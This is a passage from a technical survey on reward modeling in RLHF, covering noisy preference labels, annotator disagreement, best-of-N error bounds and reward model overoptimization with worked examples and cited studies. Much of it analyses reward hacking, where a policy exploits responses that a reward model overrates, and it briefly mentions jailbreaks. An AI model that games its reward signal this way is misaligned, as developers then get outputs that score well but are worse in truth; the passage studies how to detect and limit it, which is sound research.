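Reweighting can correct errors that depend on the pair. Qu and colleagues show that giving labels for A the weight g₊ and labels for B the weight g₋ adds ln(g₊/g₋) to the learned margin. In the hurried-annotator example, labels for the short answer would need three times the weight of labels for the long one to bring the short answer's learned preference probability from 43.5% back to 70%. With clean validation labels, a second model could learn these weights.

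Clean labels are often unavailable, so Qu and colleagues instead choose weights that keep the model's preferences stable when the prompt is translated into Chinese and back. This improved results most at medium and high noise rates, but the tests used randomly flipped labels. The method probably would not remove a length bias, since rewording a prompt does not change which response is longer.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) look for labels that contradict those of similar responses. Optimal transport matches two sets of points so that the total distance between matched points is as small as possible. Here it matches labeled responses to the model's predictions, and the distance is small if the texts are similar and the label is close to the predicted score. Ordinary optimal transport has to match every label, but their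 partial version matches only a share κ and leaves out the labels that would add the most distance. On synthetic data, κ = 0.6 excluded all the wrong labels, and on several benchmarks the method outperformed existing ways of handling noisy labels.

To choose κ, the developer has to estimate how many labels are wrong. Pan and colleagues used an automatic tool, Cleanlab, to flag suspicious labels in public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP, a collection of preferences from Reddit.

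These can't all be rates of random error. If 48% of SHP's labels were random flips, 10,000 of them would be about as informative as 20 clean ones. Yet a linear reward that Pukdee and colleagues trained on 10,000 SHP pairs agreed with another reward model's preferences on 78.4% of pairs from UltraFeedback. Part of the explanation may be that Pan and colleagues score responses individually. A response can win its comparison and still be poor, so the tool may flag a label that is correct for the pair.

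Excluding inconsistent labels also does not remove consistent errors. If annotators favor length throughout a dataset, similar responses have similarly biased labels, and the accurate labels are the ones that stand out. The method may also exclude the views of a minority.

### More labels and more rewards

Repeated annotation helps when errors are independent. If flips have reduced the probability that an annotator chooses the right response from a true value of 0.9 to 0.74, a majority vote of three annotators chooses it 83% of the time. But voting also amplifies mistakes that most annotators share. On the pair where hurried annotators choose the short answer 43.5% of the time, a majority vote of three chooses it only 40% of the time.

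Repeated labels reveal disagreement, but to find its cause, the developer needs to know which labels came from the same person. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer direct answers and 40% always prefer qualified ones. Labels from two different annotators on two prompts match 52% of the time, while two labels from the same annotator always match. If every annotator wavered and chose the direct answer 60% of the time, two labels would match 52% of the time whether or not they came from the same annotator. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) points out that methods which average over annotators lose this information.

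*MiCRo* (2025) fits several Bradley-Terry models, one for each hidden group, with group weights that depend on the prompt. In the example with three answers, two such models could reproduce both rankings, but a single reward cannot. The developer still has to choose the number of groups and decide which group's reward to use for a given user.

Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a single reward model to predict a distribution of rewards for each response. They used HH-RLHF, where some annotators judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without indicating which goal applied to each comparison. The predicted distributions were wide where the two goals conflicted. Penalizing responses with uncertain rewards made the model much less likely to prefer answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

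A bias that all annotators share produces no disagreement, so developers can't detect it from annotator identities or additional groups. To measure it, they need comparisons in which they control the answer, such as two versions of the same response that differ only in length. If annotators prefer the longer version 60% of the time, length alone adds about 0.4 to the margin on those pairs.

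## What remains of the error when a policy is optimized against the reward model

A reward model with a small average error can still produce a poor policy. The minimax rates bound the squared error averaged over responses like those in the training data, but optimization favors responses whose reward the model overestimates and moves the policy towards responses that the training data hardly cover. Early stopping and the L2 penalty lower the average error, but only part of that improvement carries over to the policy.

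### Average error and selected error

The simplest way to optimize against a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N responses to a prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest predicted reward. Suppose one response in a thousand contains a trick that makes the reward model overestimate its reward by 2, enough to beat all other responses, and the reward model scores the rest exactly right. The average squared error is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, about the same as for the best ridge fit in the running example. Best-of-10 picks a trick response 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time.

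Best-of-N makes no response more than N times as likely as it was under the starting policy. If the average squared error is ε², the chosen response therefore has a mean squared error of at most Nε², and a mean absolute error of at most √N · ε. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn this into a bound on regret, the true reward lost compared with some better policy. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is of order

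C/N + √(Nε²),

up to a logarithmic factor. The coverage C measures how much more often the better policy writes its responses than the starting policy does. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response, and the second rises because it is also more likely to contain an overrated one.

Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a regret below √(Cε²)/4, and that best-of-N, even with the best N, can guarantee only a regret of order ε^(2/3). In the running example, eight times as many labels cut the average squared error to a quarter of its original value, but they lower the best possible guarantee on regret only to a half and the best-of-N guarantee only to 63%.

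When a policy is trained by reinforcement learning, a similar factor multiplies the average error. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) defines it as √(1 + χ²), where χ² measures how far the policy's responses have moved from the reward model's training data. If the predicted rewards follow a normal distribution and training only shifts its mean, the factor is e^KL, where KL is the divergence between the new policy and the old one. The factor is about 7 at a KL of 2 and about 148 at a KL of 5, so a bound on the average error soon becomes too loose to be useful.

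These are worst cases, but results from real reward models offer little reassurance. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) examined best-of-32 choices by 14 reward models, including a simple length rule, on five benchmarks with checkable answers. Nearly every measure of agreement with the truth guaranteed only that regret would not exceed its largest possible value. In 30 of the 70 combinations of model and benchmark, the reward model did worse than always picking the sample at one fixed position, with the position chosen in hindsight. Pairwise accuracy was still useful for comparing models, since ranking them by accuracy had a median correlation of 0.86 with ranking them by actual regret.

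### Best-of-N when errors are random

Suppose the true rewards r of the starting policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance τ². The predicted reward is r̂ = r + e, where e is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance s². The predicted rewards have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and the expected value of the highest of N predicted rewards is m_N√(τ² + s²), where m_N is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal draws.

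A response with predicted reward r̂ has an average true reward of ρr̂, where

ρ = τ²/(τ² + s²)

is the reliability, the true variance divided by the total variance. The expected true gain of the chosen response is therefore

ρ · m_N√(τ² + s²) = √ρ · τm_N.

Since τm_N is the gain with a perfect reward model, random error multiplies the gain by the square root of the reliability. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) derives the same factor for linear rewards. The table gives gains in units of τ when the error variance is a quarter of the true variance (ρ = 0.8) and when the two are equal (ρ = 0.5).

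| N | Gain with a perfect model | Predicted gain, ρ = 0.8 | True gain, ρ = 0.8 | Predicted gain, ρ = 0.5 | True gain, ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.80 | 2.24 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.62 | 2.90 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With the noisier model, a developer has to sample 100 responses to gain what a perfect model would gain from 16. Halving the error variance raises the true gain by 15% for the noisier model and by 5% for the less noisy one.

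The true gain keeps rising with N however noisy the model is. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same reasoning to conclude that independent normal errors cannot make true reward fall during optimization. When overoptimization does make it fall, the errors must have some other form.

If the model also shrinks all true differences by the same factor, the correlation between predicted and true reward replaces √ρ. Squared error penalizes this shrinkage, but best-of-N does not, because it uses only the order of the rewards. The λ with the lowest squared error therefore may not lead to the best choices.

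### Heavy tails and unfamiliar responses

Very large errors are sometimes much more common than under a normal distribution. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an error exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. If true rewards have much lighter tails, an extreme predicted reward almost always comes from an extreme error. The paper proves, under slightly stronger conditions and for errors independent of true reward, that the average true reward of responses above a predicted-reward threshold returns to the average over all responses as the threshold rises. If the errors are sufficiently light-tailed and true reward has no upper limit, the average true reward above the threshold grows without bound.

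A KL penalty does not prevent this failure. Suppose the chance of a predicted reward above t is t^(−3). A policy that produces rewards above 1,000 once in a thousand responses, instead of once in a billion, raises its average predicted reward by more than 1 at a KL of only 0.013. With a threshold of a million, the same increase takes a KL of less than 0.00003.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not appear to have this problem. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama model were roughly normal. Kwa and colleagues also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. Using the best one in 1% of responses would have raised the average reward by only 0.026 at a KL divergence of 13.35, a very small gain for that much divergence. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, but Kwa and colleagues add that real errors are probably not independent of true reward.

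In kernel regression, an L2 penalty offers some protection against extreme errors because it limits the norm of the reward function r. Since |r(u)| ≤ ‖r‖√k(u, u), a limit on the norm caps every reward if the kernel is bounded. Weight decay at the usual settings is too weak to impose such a cap on a fine-tuned language model.

Errors can also grow as responses become less like the training data. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained only on comparisons that the longer answer won, which keeps rewarding length after it stops helping. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect exactly for a handful of possible outputs, with a proxy reward that is too high for two rare, bad ones. Best-of-N first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68. As N grows towards 4,096, it selects one of the bad outputs more and more often, and the true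 reward falls towards 0.10.

Yu and colleagues measured a similar decline with Llama 3.2 3B on school mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. They trained a small network on typical responses to predict the reward model's hidden states, and subtracted a penalty from the reward wherever the network predicted them badly. With this penalty, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at N = 512. The reward model was unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from avoiding unfamiliar responses.

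### How smaller rewards make a policy more cautious

The scale of the rewards makes no difference to best-of-N, but it matters when a developer trains the policy to maximize its average predicted reward minus β times its KL from the starting policy π₀. The best policy under this objective is

π(response) ∝ π₀(response) · exp(r̂/β).

Halving every r̂ has the same effect as doubling β. Under the normal model above, this policy has

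true gain = τ²/β and KL = (τ² + s²)/(2β²).

With τ² = s² = 1 and β = 1, the gain and the KL both equal 1. Halving the predicted rewards reduces the gain to 0.5 and the KL to 0.25. Eliminating β gives a gain of τ√(2ρ · KL), so the scale of the predicted rewards doesn't affect the gain at a given KL, and random error multiplies the gain by √ρ, as in best-of-N.

An L2 penalty on the reward model shrinks its rewards, so a policy trained with the same KL coefficient β stays closer to its starting point. If the policy would otherwise have moved too far, the reward model will seem to have improved, although a larger β could have had the same effect. Early stopping can create the same false impression by keeping margins small. Shrinkage changes the policy's preferences when it is uneven, suppressing weak patterns more than strong ones. A developer can isolate this effect by comparing policies at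 equal KL, or by rescaling each reward model's outputs to the same variance on the starting policy's responses.

Label noise also changes the effective β. Flipping 20% of the labels shrinks small margins to 60% of their size, which acts like multiplying β by 1.67. Overfitting that doubles the margins acts like halving β.

*Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that strengthening the reward signal by a factor weakens the KL penalty by the same factor, and that changing the learning rate cannot compensate for this. In a simulation with a strengthened signal, the original objective peaked at around step 70 and then fell. Without a KL term, the scale of the rewards probably matters little because the Adam optimizer cancels it, as Gao and colleagues note.

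The exponential formula describes only the end point of training. In theory, resetting π₀ to the current policy k times during training is equivalent to dividing β by k. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that the two methods gave equivalent reward model scores, as predicted, but that the true reward was significantly higher with resets than with a smaller β. Policies with the same reward model score can therefore differ in true reward depending on how they were trained.

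### How the gain grows with the number of comparisons

More labels make the reward model more reliable and also let the policy move further before it overoptimizes. Aouad and colleagues derive a joint limit for M comparisons and a KL budget K. In their model, responses have independent normal rewards with standard deviation σ, and each response is a possible answer to a given prompt with probability p. The gain over the starting policy is then at most

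σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The first limit is the most a policy can gain by moving a distance K, even when every reward is known. The second comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM can answer the prompt, and the policy has no information about the others. It therefore cannot do better than the maximum of about 2pM normally distributed values, which is roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues construct datasets and reward models that attain the same order of growth. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to ln(pM), since a smaller K leaves information unused and a larger one risks overoptimization.

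The bound rises very slowly with M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(ln M) by only 40%.

The upper limit is the same for noisy Bradley-Terry labels, and Aouad and colleagues show that a policy can still approach it. They compare every pair among about √(2M) responses and score each response by its share of wins. Each response takes part in many comparisons, so the noise averages out, and the loss from choosing by this score goes to zero as M grows. For smaller M, the guaranteed gain includes a constant that depends on the noise. The proof's bound on the loss is far too loose to predict actual losses. If the noise scale equals σ, the bound falls below σ only at around 10^70 comparisons.

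In their experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters replaced people, and its scores counted as true rewards. They trained smaller reward models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons and tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each model, they recorded the highest true gain over all values of N or β. They then fitted a + b√(ln M) to these gains across ten dataset sizes. The table shows the share of variation this curve explained.

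| Reward model | Labels | Best-of-N | Exponential policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | Noise-free | 0.992 | 0.991 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | 0.951 | 0.947 |
| 1.7 billion | Noise-free | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | 0.963 | 0.953 |
| 4 billion | Noise-free | 0.972 | 0.970 |

The fits rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they are much weaker evidence for the square root of the logarithm over the logarithm. For the smallest model, the logarithm explained 0.990 of the variation without noise, and with noise it did slightly better than its square root (0.954 against 0.951). A good fit also shows only that the gain keeps growing at this pace with noisy labels, not how much the noise reduces it.

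The theory treats the rewards of different responses as independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any others, whereas kernel regression also uses the comparison to estimate rewards for similar responses. The experiments used new prompts and therefore depended on this kind of generalization. The curve still fits, which is encouraging, but the theorem does not explain why.

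### Overoptimization with and without label noise

Overoptimization occurs even when the training labels contain no random noise. Gao and colleagues also used a large reward model in place of people and always labeled the response with the higher score as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on up to 90,000 such comparisons. As optimization continued, the true reward rose and then fell. With d = √KL, it followed

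d(a − bd) for best-of-N and d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. The second form also fits methods without a separate reward model, as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found.

In one comparison, training the reward model for four epochs instead of one left the true reward unchanged, while training for one epoch on four times as much data raised it substantially. The labels had no random noise, so this does not show that extra epochs are safe with human labels. Varying the KL penalty changed how far the policy moved but not its true reward at a given distance, so the penalty acted like stopping policy training early.

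Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with and without 25% wrong labels (*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, 2024). They trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their rewards in three ways: the mean, the lowest of the five, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-N with up to 12,500 responses, ensembles improved on single models by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the mean still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the other two did not.

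The five models shared the same wrong labels, so averaging could remove only the part of the error that varied between seeds. If the error variance equals the true variance and half of it is common to all five, averaging raises the gain by 12% under the normal model. Much of the 75% therefore probably came from avoiding the late decline. All the models trained for five epochs, so the experiment does not show whether stopping earlier would have reduced the need for an ensemble.

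In reinforcement learning, the cautious ensembles prevented overoptimization with a KL penalty of 0.01, without noticeably reducing performance. A single model trained on noisy labels needed a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced the final true reward.

Collecting new labels on the policy's own responses addresses the problem more directly. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of labeling, reward training and policy training, again with a larger reward model as the judge. After the first round, the true reward collapsed below zero once the KL exceeded about 200. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high KL. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best, but using only the latest round's labels also helped a great deal. Since using only the latest labels kept the amount of data constant, much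 of the benefit came from labeling the policy's own responses.

Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. Restarting each round from the original policy was most reliable, because policies that had already overoptimized were hard to repair. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also predicts a limit to what new rounds can do. If its constants stay the same, new rounds reduce the loss from b but don't change a, and random error acts through a.

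### What cleaner rewards add to a cautious policy

Gao and colleagues' formula for best-of-N allows a rough comparison of the two approaches. The true reward, d(a − bd), peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). If random label noise lowers the reliability from 1 to 0.5 and leaves b unchanged, it multiplies a by √0.5. This halves both the highest attainable gain and the KL at which the policy reaches it. In this case, controlling label noise could recover up to half of the noise-free gain and would let the policy move further before the true reward declines.

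Optimizing the policy too far can reduce the gain more than label noise does. At twice the best d, or four times the best KL, the formula gives a gain of zero even with clean labels. A developer who uses the noisy reward model but stops at the right point would still keep half of the best possible gain. Cautious ensembles help more when labels are noisy, which suggests that label noise may also increase b. If so, regularization would also help delay the decline.

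Held-out labels from the original dataset can help a developer choose λ or the stopping time for the reward model, but they cannot show when to stop optimizing the policy. For that, the developer needs new judgments of the responses the policy generates as it moves away from its starting point.
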